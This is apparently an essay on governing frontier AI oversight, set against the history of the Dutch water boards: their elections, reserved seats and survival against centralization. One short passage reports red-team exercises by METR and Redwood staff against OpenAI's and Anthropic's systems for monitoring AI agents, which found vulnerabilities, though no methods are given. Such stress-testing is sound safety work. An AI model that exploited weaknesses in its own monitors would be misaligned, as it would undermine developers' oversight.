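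METR used its freedom to disagree. After reading the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, it accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its access would probably have left out the point about the threshold.

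Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report because its contents were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White (2026) accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

Anthropic has a real reason for secrecy that a water board lacks. Publishing how one developer speeds up its research could make its rivals faster, while publishing the location of a weak stretch of dike doesn't make the sea rise. But secrecy also protects the company's profits, and an outsider can't tell which of the two reasons explains a given redaction. The company should not decide alone what to redact. A public body with a duty of secrecy could read everything and decide what has to stay confidential, and a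 parliamentary committee could question that body.

### Sharing, lending and placing evaluators

Countries too small to test frontier models themselves could share a technical body, as the water boards share STOWA. The case for sharing is even stronger for AI than for dikes, because soil differs from dike to dike, while national institutes would all be testing the same few models. Britain's institute already publishes its testing software, Inspect, for others to use.

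A larger shared body could also afford to protect what it learns. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Any organisation that holds developers' secrets needs security specialists, however few evaluators it employs, which is the same problem as the five-kilometre dike. But a mistake by a single shared body could affect every government that relies on it. Nobody can force governments to merge their institutes, as the Dutch provinces forced polders to merge, and developers may refuse to give secrets to a body that answers to many states.

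Lending staff is faster. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Earlier that year, a METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic and had also found new vulnerabilities. So a few skilled visitors can find weaknesses that a much larger staff has missed, at least when the task is to break something.

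Staff seconded from a developer to an overseer would know where to look for problems. But those who expect to return to the company, or still own its shares, have a reason to overlook them. Even without such a motive, experts tend to defend the institution they belong to. An overseer could require secondees to sell their shares and bar them from working on their former employer's models, though that would waste much of what they know.

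Anthropic has gone furthest in placing outsiders inside a company. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access much like that of employees. The company says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy whose business partnership with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the independence requirement.

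Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace but kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, commented that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests are important because a finding that only six people could have made depends entirely on trust in them.

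The arrangement lets METR see much more than an outside test of a finished model would, but Anthropic can end it. The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more secure arrangement. It stations its own inspectors at each nuclear power plant, pays them itself and moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. The law gives them access to the plant even if the operator objects. Evaluators placed at AI developers would need the same legal right of entry before their position resembled that of a Dutch dike inspector.

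## Who had a vote on the boards

Inspectors with a legal right of entry have power over other people's property, so somebody has to control them. Landowners controlled the water boards' inspectors for centuries, and residents now do most of this by voting every four years. Historians who have studied the records mostly reject the claim, often made by the boards' defenders, that the boards are the oldest democratic institutions in the Netherlands. If the claim were true, the boards would be a good model for putting experts under public control.

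### The oldest Dutch democracy

The claim is part of a larger story about the "polder model", the Dutch habit of settling economic policy in long talks between employers, trade unions and the government. In this story, medieval farmers learned to compromise because they had to work together to keep the water out, and the Dutch have kept doing so ever since.

Soens thinks van Tielhof's book has ended the myth of the democratic water board. Influence on the boards was as unequal as everything else in society. He writes that most people on the coast would have thought it dangerous nonsense to give the owner of a small garden as much say as a great landowner. Another review of the book, van der Meulen's *Waterbeheer en ideologische belangen in de premoderne Nederlanden* (2023), repeats the book's finding that the Dutch of the time considered "democracy" a dirty word.

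Ordinary farmers did take part, however. In fifteenth-century Holland, landowners elected board members by name, from several candidates and after a debate, a practice Soens calls unique. A voting list from 1459 survives for Oud-Reijerwaard, a polder in the south of Holland. The sea had taken the land in 1375. When people diked part of it again in 1404 and 1405, they divided it into 42 farms, most of about ten hectares, which went back to the old families. Soens doubts it is a coincidence that the list comes from a place where owners held such similar amounts of land.

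Participation then narrowed. Landowners had met at the sluice, at the mill or in a parish church, where anyone could turn up. Around 1400 the largest Flemish board began holding its general meetings in the centre of Bruges, and others moved to council chambers in town halls. This suited owners who lived in town. Van Tielhof also found new rules that kept people with little land out of the meetings. Almost all the evidence of women helping to run water boards dates from before 1550. By 1747 one board in Holland was giving its members expensive cushions embroidered with their coats of arms.

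Seats reserved for particular groups are nearly as old as the boards. In 1323 the city of Utrecht had two guaranteed seats on the eleven-member board for a dike on the river Lek.

Historians still disagree about who started the boards. Soens credits free farmers, who supplied the labour and, in his view, the leadership. Van Tielhof replies that no document shows free farmers taking the initiative. In the Alblasserwaard, east of Rotterdam, the nobleman Willem van Brederode held nine lordships and founded the board by contract with other nobles. In Groningen the abbot of Aduard took the lead, because his abbey owned fields scattered on both sides of the city. Van Tielhof's evidence about land ownership in these two cases strengthens her account. But abbeys and noble families kept archives and farmers mostly did not, so the lack of such documents is weak evidence that farmers didn't take the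 initiative. The ring dike of West Friesland, which dates from about 1250, supports Soens, because the area then had hardly any regional elite.

Drawing on van Tielhof's work, Morera notes that the small local boards were more open but also quarrelled more, while the powerful owners who ran the large networks agreed more easily. Van Tielhof found the most intensive participation in Gelderland villages that had no real water board.

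Whether the boards are the oldest Dutch democracy therefore depends on what "democracy" means. Their contested elections go back at least to the fifteenth century. But if democracy means that every adult resident has an equal vote, the boards are among the country's youngest democracies. Parliament has had universal suffrage since 1919, while residents first voted for the water boards in 1995.

### No payment without consent

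Even boards that a few families controlled kept the old rule that landowners had to agree in advance to spending from the common fund. On the yearly day of accounts, the landowners met for a meal and checked what the work had cost.

The rule could protect people who wanted to benefit from water works without paying for them. In 1549 the dijkgraaf of Nijmegen took the lord and landowners of nearby Batenburg to court for refusing to help pay for a gate in a drainage channel. He appealed to the common good and the duties of neighbours. The court decided for Batenburg, mainly because the lordship was legally independent. The judges added that its landowners had never wanted the gate, agreed to it or promised any money.

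Consent could also become a formality. In the Arkemheen polder in Gelderland, the board stopped presenting an itemised estimate and gave only a rough total, which the meeting approved with a standard "Accoord". Van Tielhof thinks declining involvement could be both a cause and a result of such changes.

People sometimes had to pay without having any say. Morera found that the small owners and craftsmen around Arles first appear in the records in the 1770s, because the large owners, by then mostly clergy, wanted them to contribute.

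### "Interest, pay, say" as an argument

The Dutch turned these habits into the principle of "interest, pay, say". Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. A water board's work matters more to some groups than to others.
2. Groups with an interest in the work should pay for it, in proportion to that interest.
3. Whoever pays should have a say in how the board spends the money.
4. Each group should therefore have seats in proportion to its interest.

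In a polder full of farmers, votes matched both interest and tax almost automatically. A farmer who owned a tenth of the land had a tenth of the interest, paid a tenth of the tax and could expect about a tenth of the votes. Nobody needed to ask whether votes followed interest or tax, because each farmer's share of both was the same.

Allocating seats by payment or by interest gave the same result until people other than farmers began to pay. In post-war Zuid-Holland, seats followed payment, so low taxes on buildings protected the farmers' majority. In the 1970s the responsible minister proposed that seats should follow interest instead, so that people who lived off the land would be well represented. Each rule favoured the farmers at the time, which suggests that the principle left a lot of discretion to whoever applied it.

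Laura Bromet, a member of Parliament for the Green Left party, attacked the third premise in *Memorie van toelichting*, the explanatory memorandum to a bill. She pointed out that companies pay corporation tax without getting seats in Parliament in return. Defenders answer that a water board is different because it is a functional government with a single task, so one can say in advance whom that task serves.

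Dividing seats among interests was already hard in 1979, when a committee of the boards' association tried it. The committee separated general interests, which everyone living in a district shares, from the specific interests of groups such as farmers. Two Social Democrats on the committee dissented, arguing that the boards' work had become so entangled with the rest of government that any division of seats would be arbitrary. Members of Parliament later asked why shipping and fishing had no seats.

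The first premise is the most convincing. If a board raises the water level in its ditches to help a nature reserve, a family in town will hardly notice, but a farmer may lose part of his harvest. Equal votes don't reflect how much each person has at stake. Bromet replies that farmers do well enough without special seats. In 2018, 13 of the 21 boards had at least seven farmers on them, and on most of those boards more farmers had won election than held reserved seats.

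### Votes for residents

Until 1920 only the owners of farmland could vote, according to Bromet. The Delfland board, around Delft, was the first to give owners of buildings a vote. In 1978 the Social Democrats proposed letting residents elect half of each board, and the progressive liberal party D66 wanted general elections for all the seats. Parliament adopted neither proposal.

The Water Boards Act of 1992 gave residents seats on the boards and, at the same time, made them pay water board tax. Voters chose individual candidates rather than parties, because the province had already fixed each group's number of seats. The system worked badly. Most voters did not know what a water board did or who the candidates were, so the names at the top of the ballot paper nearly always won. Organised groups such as farmers got more than their share of the votes. Votes for candidates who lost, or who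 already had enough votes to win, had no effect.

Party lists replaced this system at the elections of 2008. The Christian Democrats objected that parties would make the boards political. Their water specialist had worked for the national farmers' organisation, LTO, and the old system suited farmers. But Wagemakers, a senator from the same party, thought boards with party lists and ever wider duties had become ordinary government, for which the Constitution required general elections. He called it very undemocratic to let organisations chosen by the government appoint members.

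Conservation groups and the anglers' federation responded by founding their own list, Water Natuurlijk ("Water, naturally"), according to Weekblad De Brug's *Politiek in het waterschap* (2026). The Green Left, D66 and later the pro-European party Volt joined it instead of running their own candidates, though many voters did not know this.

### The fight over reserved seats

From 2008, interest groups appointed seven to nine members of each board. The Chamber of Commerce chose the members for business, LTO chose those for farming, and an association of landowners chose those for forests and nature. In 2019 these reserved seats made up 160 of the 602 board seats nationwide, or 27 percent.

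Farmers were the most over-represented. Some years earlier, agriculture paid 6.0 percent of the boards' taxes but had 12.4 percent of all seats reserved for it. Farmers also won elected seats, which brought their share to between 17 and 38 percent. In 2014 the OECD warned that the Dutch way of representing interest groups had given some groups too much weight, though it did not single out the water boards.

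Bromet's bill would have abolished all the reserved seats. She argued that the groups holding them were paying a smaller share than before. The average share that residents paid through their own levy had risen from 26 percent in 1995 to 41.2 percent in 2019. She also thought the appointed members pushed costs onto households. In 2019 the cost of water management rose by €52 million and the households' bill by €53 million. Those figures are consistent with her suspicion but don't prove it, because rising house prices were also shifting the burden to homeowners, regardless of who sat on the boards.

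The Tweede Kamer's *Het volledig democratiseren van de waterschapsbesturen* (2022), the record of a debate in the lower house, lists the opponents' main arguments. They said the boards had done well for 800 years, their task had not changed, the appointed seats protected minorities, and farmers' interests would otherwise be overlooked. The first argument is weak because interest groups had been appointing members in this form only since 2008. The concern for minorities is more serious, but this minority was good at winning elections.

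Pieter Grinwis of the Christian Union, a small Protestant party, proposed a compromise, which passed. It dropped only the business seats and limited farming and nature to two each, according to Agraaf's *Geborgde zetels waterschappen blijven voortbestaan*. Bromet and her co-sponsor, Tjeerd de Groot of D66, still preferred full abolition, but they told the Senate that fewer reserved seats would come closer to "one man, one vote" (Eerste Kamer papers). Before the Senate voted, a member for the right-wing Forum for Democracy said the water boards were just about the only public body in the country that worked well (Eerste Kamer, 2022).

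The *Wet van 9 december 2022 tot wijziging van de Waterschapswet* (Staatsblad, 2022) also ended the rule that at least one member of each executive board had to hold a reserved seat. The law took effect on 17 December 2022, three months before the next elections. Under the decree in the Staatsblad (2022), publication a day later would have delayed most of it until January 2024.

Reserved seats now make up 84 of the 602, or 14 percent, and farming has half of them. Farming's 7 percent of all seats is close to the twelfth of the water system levy that farms pay, so farmers' seats again roughly match their payment. The nature seats don't match payment in this way. The board around Utrecht charges about 24 times as much for a hectare of farmland as for a hectare of nature reserve, yet farming and nature have two seats each. The nature seats make more sense as a way to represent nature itself,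 which cannot vote.

### What turnout shows

| Election | Turnout | How people voted |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2007 | usually 20 to 25% | for individuals, on a separate date |
| 2008 | 22.68% | for party lists, on a separate date |
| 2015 | 43.7% | for party lists, on the day of the provincial elections |
| 2019 | 51.25% | as in 2015 |
| 2023 | 53.6% | as in 2015 |

Party lists did not raise turnout in 2008, but holding the water board elections on the same day as the provincial elections later nearly doubled it. Many of the extra voters probably came for the provincial election and filled in the water board ballot because it was there. Only about 1 percent of water board voters in 2023 left the ballot blank.

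In 2023 the Farmer-Citizen Movement (BBB), a young party with strong rural support, came first in both the provincial and the water board elections, and some voters may have chosen it in both. It won 19.9 percent of the water board vote and 118 of the 518 elected seats, ahead of Water Natuurlijk with 97. Even after the cut in reserved seats, farming had 160 seats that year, counting its remaining reserved seats and every BBB member as a voice for farming, which is a crude assumption. All the interest groups together had held the same number by appointment in 2019.

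### Protective democracy

In 2000, when turnout was still low, the Dutch scholars Boogers and Tops offered a more comforting explanation. In what they called "protective democracy", elections exist to control the people in charge and stop them from abusing their power, and voters do not need to help set policy. On this view, residents who stay at home are showing that they see no serious problem.

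The theory that low turnout is a sign of trust is partly true, because people rarely vote to express satisfaction with a service such as sewage treatment. But it doesn't fit the later figures. Turnout rose from 23 to 44 percent between 2008 and 2015, which under this theory would mean that trust in the boards collapsed in seven years. The change of election date is a much simpler explanation. The surveys of the 1990s also suggest ignorance more than contentment, since people cannot approve of a body whose work they do not know.

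Low turnout also changes who wins. Suppose farmers are 5 percent of eligible voters in a district and 80 percent of them vote. If only 20 percent of the other residents vote, farmers cast 17 percent of the votes. If half of the others vote, the farmers' share falls to 8 percent. Low turnout therefore gives more power to the people with the most to gain from the board, who may be the ones an election should keep in check.

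Voters also have to notice an abuse before they can punish it. They see a flooded street, but hardly anyone notices a tax formula that moves costs from one group to another.

### The elections of March 2027

The next elections are on 17 March 2027, again on the same day as the provincial ones. Unie van Waterschappen's *Plan van aanpak verkiezingen 2027* (2025) estimates that they will cost the boards €16.6 million, or a little over one euro per eligible voter. Most of the money goes to the municipalities, which run the polling stations. The boards' association plans a national campaign aimed especially at big cities, first-time voters and people who do not speak Dutch. It will also offer an online tool that compares voters' opinions with those of the parties, which people completed 2.7 million times in 2023. In that year's elections, 4,667 candidates stood for 255 parties.

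The boards are also looking for candidates. HHNK, the board north of Amsterdam, invited possible candidates to three information sessions in May and June 2026, according to its *2027 Water Board Elections*.

On 24 November 2026, Nieuwe Oogst's *Dit zijn de agrariërs voor landbouwzetels in het waterschap* (2026) named 32 appointees to the reserved farm seats on 16 boards, almost four months before the public votes. LTO Noord, the farmers' organisation for much of the country, had guided the selection. Most provinces were slower to update their rules. Unie van Waterschappen's *Ledenbrief waterschapsverkiezingen*, a letter to the boards, warned that all but one of the provincial regulations still contained the old numbers of seats.

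The parties have changed too. Water Natuurlijk's *Verkiezingsprogramma 2027* is a joint programme with national parties, including the Green Left, Labour and D66. In the Hollandse Delta district, south of Rotterdam, these parties will run on one list, and three of the four BBB members elected in 2023 have left the party's group. That account comes from a supporter of Water Natuurlijk, but it fits a pattern of board elections depending more and more on national politics.

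### Votes for payers, or votes for everyone

"Interest, pay, say" worked while the same person had the interest, paid and voted. Frontier AI fails this part of the transfer test because these roles fall to different people.

If an overseer's votes went to those who paid for it, who held them would depend on how it was funded. Large developers are to cover the costs under New York's scheme, so they would hold all the votes. The British institute is funded by general taxation, so its votes would go to taxpayers, who already elect a parliament.

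If having an interest were enough to get a vote, nearly everyone alive would qualify, because a pandemic or a runaway AI system could reach any country. A world board of 30 members, elected by population, would have one member for about 270 million people. India would have five and the United States one. The governments that host the leading developers would not accept that, whatever its merits. Within one country, the same rule would give everyone a vote, as ordinary democracy does.

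The Batenburg case is a warning for international AI rules. A country that never asked for or agreed to AI oversight can refuse to pay for it, as those landowners did, and still benefit from other countries' precautions.

The day of accounts is easier to apply to AI oversight. The public could see what an overseer has spent, which models it examined and which of its recommendations a developer refused, without voting on every test.

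### Experts and reserved seats

The EU's AI Act uses mild versions of two ways to choose an overseer's members. Its scientific panel consists of independent experts, who must not have ties to AI developers. They advise the AI Office and can alert it when a general-purpose model seems to pose a serious risk across the EU. The Act also creates an advisory forum with members from industry, small companies, civil society and universities.

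Experts are the best judges of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept, and whoever appoints them can influence what they decide. On the water boards, engineers advise the elected members, who make the decisions.

Reserved seats are more useful where an interest has no voters. The Dutch nature seats are a precedent for reserving seats for people abroad or future generations, whom national elections leave out. Choosing who speaks for them is difficult. Owners of nature reserves have an association, but future generations have no equivalent body.

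Seats are also easier to create than to remove. A government advisory committee questioned the business seats in 2015, but companies kept them for seven more years. A law that reserves seats on an AI overseer should therefore set an expiry date for them.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, gives them time and expert advice, and asks for a recommendation. The lottery partly corrects the weakness of the old water board elections, in which the best-organised groups turned up and the rest stayed at home. The correction is only partial because most people invited to an assembly usually decline.

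Britain had a small example in November 2023, during the week of the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The campaign group Connected by Data recruited 11 members of the public with different backgrounds for a People's Panel on AI. They spent several days at public events about AI, questioned experts and wrote seven recommendations. One was to create a global body in which citizens and affected groups would sit beside governments and industry. The panel showed that people without training could agree on AI policy within a week, though 11 people can't represent a country and no minister had to reply.

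Anthropic ran a larger experiment in the same year, and it had a more direct effect. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, the company asked about 1,000 Americans which rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements on an online platform and cast 38,252 votes on them. Roughly half of the ideas in the resulting list were also in the one Anthropic's staff had written. Anthropic trained one model on each list. The two scored about equally on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias.

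This was closer to a survey than to an assembly, because participants voted on short statements without meeting to discuss them. It still shows that a developer can use public opinion in training a model with little loss to its abilities. But Anthropic chose the question, ran the training and could ignore the result or end the participants' role whenever it wanted.

### Ordinary parliaments

Parliaments already give every citizen an equal vote, and they can tax, make laws and remove a minister. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

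Polls suggest that voters would support strict oversight, at least in the United States. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. In a Pew Research Center report that April, only 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of AI experts. But 58 percent of the public and 56 percent of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The two groups largely agreed about regulation despite disagreeing about AI's benefits, which weakens the argument that the public must be kept out of AI oversight because it does not understand the subject.

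The polls are more than a year old and measure what people think when asked. They do not show that many people would change their vote over AI. A member of parliament may therefore lose nothing by neglecting the subject, while developers can afford to lobby every week.

A separate election for an AI overseer would make this worse. If it had its own date, turnout would probably be as low as it was for the water boards before 2015, and developers' employees and investors would have the strongest reason to vote. If it were held on the same day as a national election, most people would vote for their usual party, and the overseer would represent little that parliament doesn't already.

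Citizens' assemblies would be more useful as a supplement to parliament. Parliament could ask an assembly a specific question, such as which kinds of test results developers must always publish, and require the minister to accept its answer or explain the refusal within three months. That would give participants more influence than the People's Panel had, while leaving the decision with people voters can remove.

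## How the boards survived attempts to centralize them

A country with an elected parliament needs a good reason to give a single subject, such as water, its own authority. The Dutch have argued about that reason since the 1960s, and officials, provinces and political parties have all proposed giving the boards' work to someone else. The boards gave up a great deal in these disputes but kept their main task.

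### The case for functional government, and against it

Supporters of functional government argue that it makes trade-offs between water management and other public goals visible. If a province ran the dikes along with roads, buses and nature areas, its politicians would settle the budget in one negotiation, and residents would struggle to find out that a new bus line had used up the money for two years of dike repairs. When a separate board runs the dikes, a town that wants to build houses in a low polder has to argue with the board, and both have to state their reasons.

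The cabinet gave this reason in 2004 for keeping the boards, after an official working group had listed transferring their tasks to Rijkswaterstaat as one option. The reasoning came from a study that the provinces' association had commissioned in 2000, which became awkward for the provinces when they led the attack on the boards in 2009.

Redmond (2026), in *Dutch Water Governance*, a case study for the University of Michigan, also credits the separate water budget with keeping the work stable when political leaders change. Redmond applies the lesson to advanced nuclear energy, a rare attempt to use the boards as a model for governing a hazardous technology.

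Critics of the boards argue that firefighting, schools and hospitals matter just as much and have no elected boards. If being essential were enough to justify one, the Dutch would need a dozen such authorities and a dozen elections that few people understood. The best answer is probably that neglected dikes take longer to notice. Parents notice within a year that a class has forty pupils, but a neglected dike can look sound for fifty years, so the politicians who cut its budget rarely face the consequences. This justifies separate funding for dikes better than for sewage treatment, because people soon notice when poorly treated sewage kills fish.

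In the 1970s, critics argued that single-purpose authorities made planning harder and let particular interests prevail over the general interest. By 2004, some thought the boards had become little more than a public works department for the provinces and hardly needed their own elections. Defenders replied that a body that levies its own taxes must be accountable to the people who pay them.

The boards' single task has also expanded over time. Havekes and van Dam report that the boards became responsible for groundwater in 2009 and, in 2011, for controlling muskrats and coypu, which dig holes in dikes.

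### Revolution, courts and a promised law

In 1795 revolutionaries with French support overthrew the Dutch Republic and dissolved every administrative body except the water boards. According to Havekes and van Dam, the new rulers thought water management was too important to leave unattended. The boards also survived Napoleon's later attempt to centralize public administration.

For practical reasons, a water board was harder to dissolve than a city council. If a polder's millers and sluice keepers stopped work in a wet November, the fields would soon flood, and the national office that might have replaced them opened only in 1798.

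The boards came out of this period less independent. The constitution of 1814 required the provinces to supervise them, allowed the provinces to amend their regulations, and gave the king supreme control over water works. In 1841 the boards lost their courts, because the state was separating powers and the boards had written the rules, inspected the dikes and judged offenders. In return they gained the right to correct violations themselves and, in an emergency, to act and spend money without first asking their representative assemblies. This exchange was good for flood defence, because being able to repair a cracked dike quickly matters more than being able to try offenders.

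The constitution of 1848, drafted by the statesman J.R. Thorbecke, provided for a general law on water boards, but the country did not get one for 144 years. Hundreds of boards each had their own regulations, which made a general law hard to write, and the boards probably did not want the interference. Until then, anyone who wanted to reform the boards as a whole had no single rule to change.

### How the state paid for the dikes without taking them

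The flood of 1953 gave the state its best opportunity to take over the boards. The emergency law for the repairs also let it supervise them in place of the provinces. Some members of Parliament accepted this only as an exception. Several of them were or had been water board officials, especially in the Catholic, Protestant and Liberal parties. The religious parties also believed that organisations outside the central state should do much of the country's public work, and water boards fitted that belief well. By 1963 the boards' association was again naming the provinces as their supervisors.

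In 1967 a working group of ministries wanted to transfer the coastal defences from the boards to the state, and its engineering argument was sound. But the discussion had started because the boards were short of money, and the subsidies that the cabinet granted over the next four years removed much of the pressure for a transfer. The boards kept most of the dikes, with the state paying most of the cost.

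The provinces were a more persistent threat. In the 1970s the province of Groningen wanted to take over all water management except small drainage works. In 1974 a study committee recommended keeping the boards, because they gave influence to the groups that paid and their borders could follow the water. It also asked for the national law that Thorbecke had promised.

When the ministry drafted that law, the provinces wanted to keep regulating the boards. The boards wanted as much as possible in the national law, most likely to depend less on provincial politicians, and they largely got it. Article 133 of the Constitution, which dates from 1983, gave them a place beside provinces and municipalities. Parliament also had the minister add a rule that regional water management should normally be the boards' task.

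The Water Boards Act of 1992 reduced volumes of provincial regulations to a few pages each. It also let the national government overrule a province, so the boards gained protection from the provinces by accepting more national power.

### The fight of 2009 to 2014

After the banking crisis, the cabinet announced in the spring of 2009 that it wanted to cut €100 million from the water budget. The boards' association responded that November by proposing that the boards again pay part of the cost of strengthening the primary flood defences. The boards would cover this expense with savings from taking over the municipalities' sewers, but the municipalities refused to give them up.

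The provinces made a counter-offer to turn the boards into provincial agencies. Both sides estimated the savings, and the boards' association also commissioned an estimate from a research centre at the University of Groningen. The table compares the three estimates with the boards' total costs of a little under €3 billion a year. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the reorganisation would have had a one-time cost of €400 million.

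| Estimate | Saving per year | Share of the boards' costs | Per inhabitant | Time to recover €400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provinces | €300–400 million | 10–13% | €18–24 | about a year |
| University of Groningen | €80 million | 2.7% | €5 | 5 years |
| Boards' association | €23 million | 0.8% | €1.40 | 17 years |

Part of the gap arises because the boards counted only administrative costs, while the provinces added overhead and work they thought two authorities were duplicating. The provinces also expected even larger savings, €550 million a year, from more efficient urban water management. Each side had an interest in its own estimate being believed. The Groningen figure deserves the most weight because it was more than three times the client's own. The researchers also stressed that reorganising would be expensive.

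Before the national elections of June 2010, most parties wanted to abolish the boards or at least reconsider them. The coalition agreement that September kept the boards but planned indirect elections for them. Its budget included the money the boards had offered, but the agreement did not give them responsibility for the sewers.

The offer worked partly because the cabinet needed savings quickly, and the provinces' plan would have produced them only after a long reorganisation, if at all. The boards could provide the money from their own taxes. Households still paid for the dikes, but through their water board bills instead of the national budget, so the finance ministry's saving was partly a transfer.

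The next coalition, of Liberals and Social Democrats, restored direct elections in November 2012, but it also wanted to reduce the boards to 10 or 12 and eventually merge them into five large regions that would replace the 12 provinces. The first step was to merge the provinces of Noord-Holland, Utrecht and Flevoland. The provinces resisted, and the government dropped that merger in 2014. The larger plan for the boards depended on the new regions and went no further.

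Meanwhile, the OECD was carrying out the review that the ministry and the boards' association had ordered in 2012. It recommended that changes in the boards' size be voluntary and come from below, and that the country test any transfer of tasks in a few areas first. It also found that no independent body monitored the boards' financial performance. The boards compared their results with one another, which can show whether a board managed a project efficiently but not whether the project was necessary. Parliament did not object when the minister decided against a reorganisation.

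### After 2014

Proposals to abolish the boards have largely disappeared from national politics. Unie van Waterschappen's *Analyse verkiezingsprogrammas op waterthemas november 2023* (2023) collected passages on water boards from the parties' election programmes, and none of those passages proposed abolition. The small Protestant party SGP wrote that nobody should tamper with the boards' position. BBB wanted to keep water safety from becoming a bargaining chip in political negotiations, and defended the farmers' reserved seats for that reason. The Unie is the boards' own association and chose the passages, but it would have had good reason to include any call for abolition as a warning to its members.

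In the Tweede Kamer's 2022 debate on the boards' reserved seats, *Het volledig democratiseren van de waterschapsbesturen*, the Liberals called the boards indispensable. In the coalition agreement *Regeerakkoord 2026-2030* (2026), the governing parties promised to involve provinces, municipalities and water boards earlier in making policy.

Pressure to centralize now comes from rising bills. In November 2026 Dries Zwart, leader of the Party for the North in Groningen's provincial assembly, called for the province's two boards to merge after one of them, Noorderzijlvest, proposed a 9.9 percent tax rise. According to OOG Groningen's *Statenlid Dries Zwart pleit voor samenvoeging Groninger waterschappen* (2026), he calculated that a family there in a home worth €477,000 pays €710 in 2026 and would pay €800 in 2027. A similar household under the other board, Hunze en Aa's, pays about €550.

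If both boards had equal numbers of such households and charged them all the same amount, each household would pay €630 this year, which is €80 less for one family and €80 more for the other. Unless the merged board also spent less, the merger would only shift costs from one group of households to the other, as equal rates once did between waterfront and inland polders. Zwart also argues that the rest of the country benefits from the sea dike at the Lauwersmeer, much as the boards' association argued in 1963.

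Flevoland has the same problem. Its board has proposed a tax increase of more than 9 percent for 2027, the second such rise in a row, compared with an expected national average of 7 percent. It expects revenue from its water system levy to grow by 7 to 11 percent a year from 2028 to 2031, or 31 to 52 percent in total, according to Omroep Flevoland's *Kosten waterschap stijgen fors, belasting moet opnieuw worden verhoogd* (2026). Having its own tax protects a board from the finance minister, but it also means that every household gets a bill from the board.

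### Why the boards are still there

The timing doesn't fit the usual explanation from the boards' defenders, that the boards survived because they performed well. They survived in 1953 even though they had just failed at their central task, in a sea flood that killed many people. In 2010, after more than half a century without another sea flood of that size, most parties wanted to abolish or reconsider them.

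The water boards' own taxes mattered in 2009, when they could offer the cabinet money. But the roughly 2,600 small boards that have disappeared in mergers since 1950 also had their own taxes, so tax income did not prevent those mergers.

Legal protection probably did more. Since 1992 a province that wanted to absorb its boards has had to overcome a national law, and in 2009 the provinces had to win over a cabinet and Parliament. Still, Article 133 sets out how provinces abolish boards, and Parliament can amend the Water Boards Act. A determined coalition in 2010 would have faced delays and legal disputes, but the law alone would not have stopped it.

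A less flattering explanation is that people with something to lose defended the boards from inside the institutions that were deciding the boards' future. The defenders included the farmers, who had a surplus of seats, long-serving board members, and boards that wanted to keep their low rates.

Such vested interests can influence a decision long before Parliament votes. Since the 1960s, a series of committees has advised on the boards, several of them set up by the boards' own association. Ministers set up others, but people usually become experts on water boards by working with them, and often come to sympathize with them. Most of the committees proposed modest changes.

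The OECD review was also connected to the boards. Herman Havekes, who later wrote the history with van Dam, and two colleagues from the boards' association belonged to the Dutch team that worked with the reviewers. The association and two individual boards also commented on the draft. Reviewers from Britain, the United States, South Africa and Portugal read the review too, and it included serious criticism, so calling it a product of the boards would be unfair. But it paid less attention than a hostile reviewer would have to whether the country needed water boards at all.

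Political parties also came to help the boards survive. Parties began to run for the boards in 2008, and each acquired members with a stake in them, although opponents of the change had feared it would weaken the boards. In 2012 the Social Democrats, long among the boards' critics, proposed in their draft programme to turn the boards into provincial agencies. By then the party was the third largest on the boards and supplied five of their 25 chairs. Its congress voted the proposal down that June. The party now shares an election programme with Water Natuurlijk and D66, another old critic of the boards.

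The boards also lobby openly. Before the October 2025 election, their association, the Unie van Waterschappen, sent joint demands to the committees writing the parties' programmes, as it told its members in *Inzet waterschappen Tweede Kamerverkiezingen 2025 en Gemeenteraadsverkiezingen 2026* (2025).

On this account, change comes when the interested groups think it will strengthen the institution, or when they are too weak to stop it. The mergers of the 1950s fit the second condition, since the small boards were easy to overrule so soon after the flood. Taking on sewage treatment fits the first, at least once the boards overcame their early reluctance, since it made them larger and harder to replace.

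This explanation covers more episodes than the others, but it is hard to refute, because any win or loss can be attributed to how strong the boards' allies were. The Social Democrats' 2012 vote is better evidence than the general pattern, because it happened in one room and the party clearly had a new stake in the boards.

### What the boards gave up

None of this shows that the boards were better than a provincial agency would have been. Keeping an institution can be sensible even if a different one would work slightly better, because replacing it costs money and distracts the staff. If the Groningen estimate was right, the Netherlands gave up a saving of about €5 per person a year to avoid that trouble. Without independent monitoring, nobody could tell whether the boards were spending too much, so politicians had to choose between estimates that differed by a factor of 17.

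The surviving boards are also very different from those that faced the revolutionaries of 1795. They have no courts, and they work under one national act, the state's dike standards and the provinces' supervision. Decades of mergers have left far fewer of them. Redmond attributes the consolidation of hundreds of local agencies into regional boards to the Water Act of 2009, but the OECD describes that act as combining eight water laws into one.

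The Dutch partly centralized water management. They moved the standards, the basic law and some of the funding to higher levels of government, and left inspection, daily management and most of the taxes with the regions. For AI oversight, too, asking which tasks belong at which level is more useful than choosing one level for everything.

### Washington against the states

In the United States, the dispute is over whether states may regulate AI companies at all. California and New York have laws for frontier developers, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

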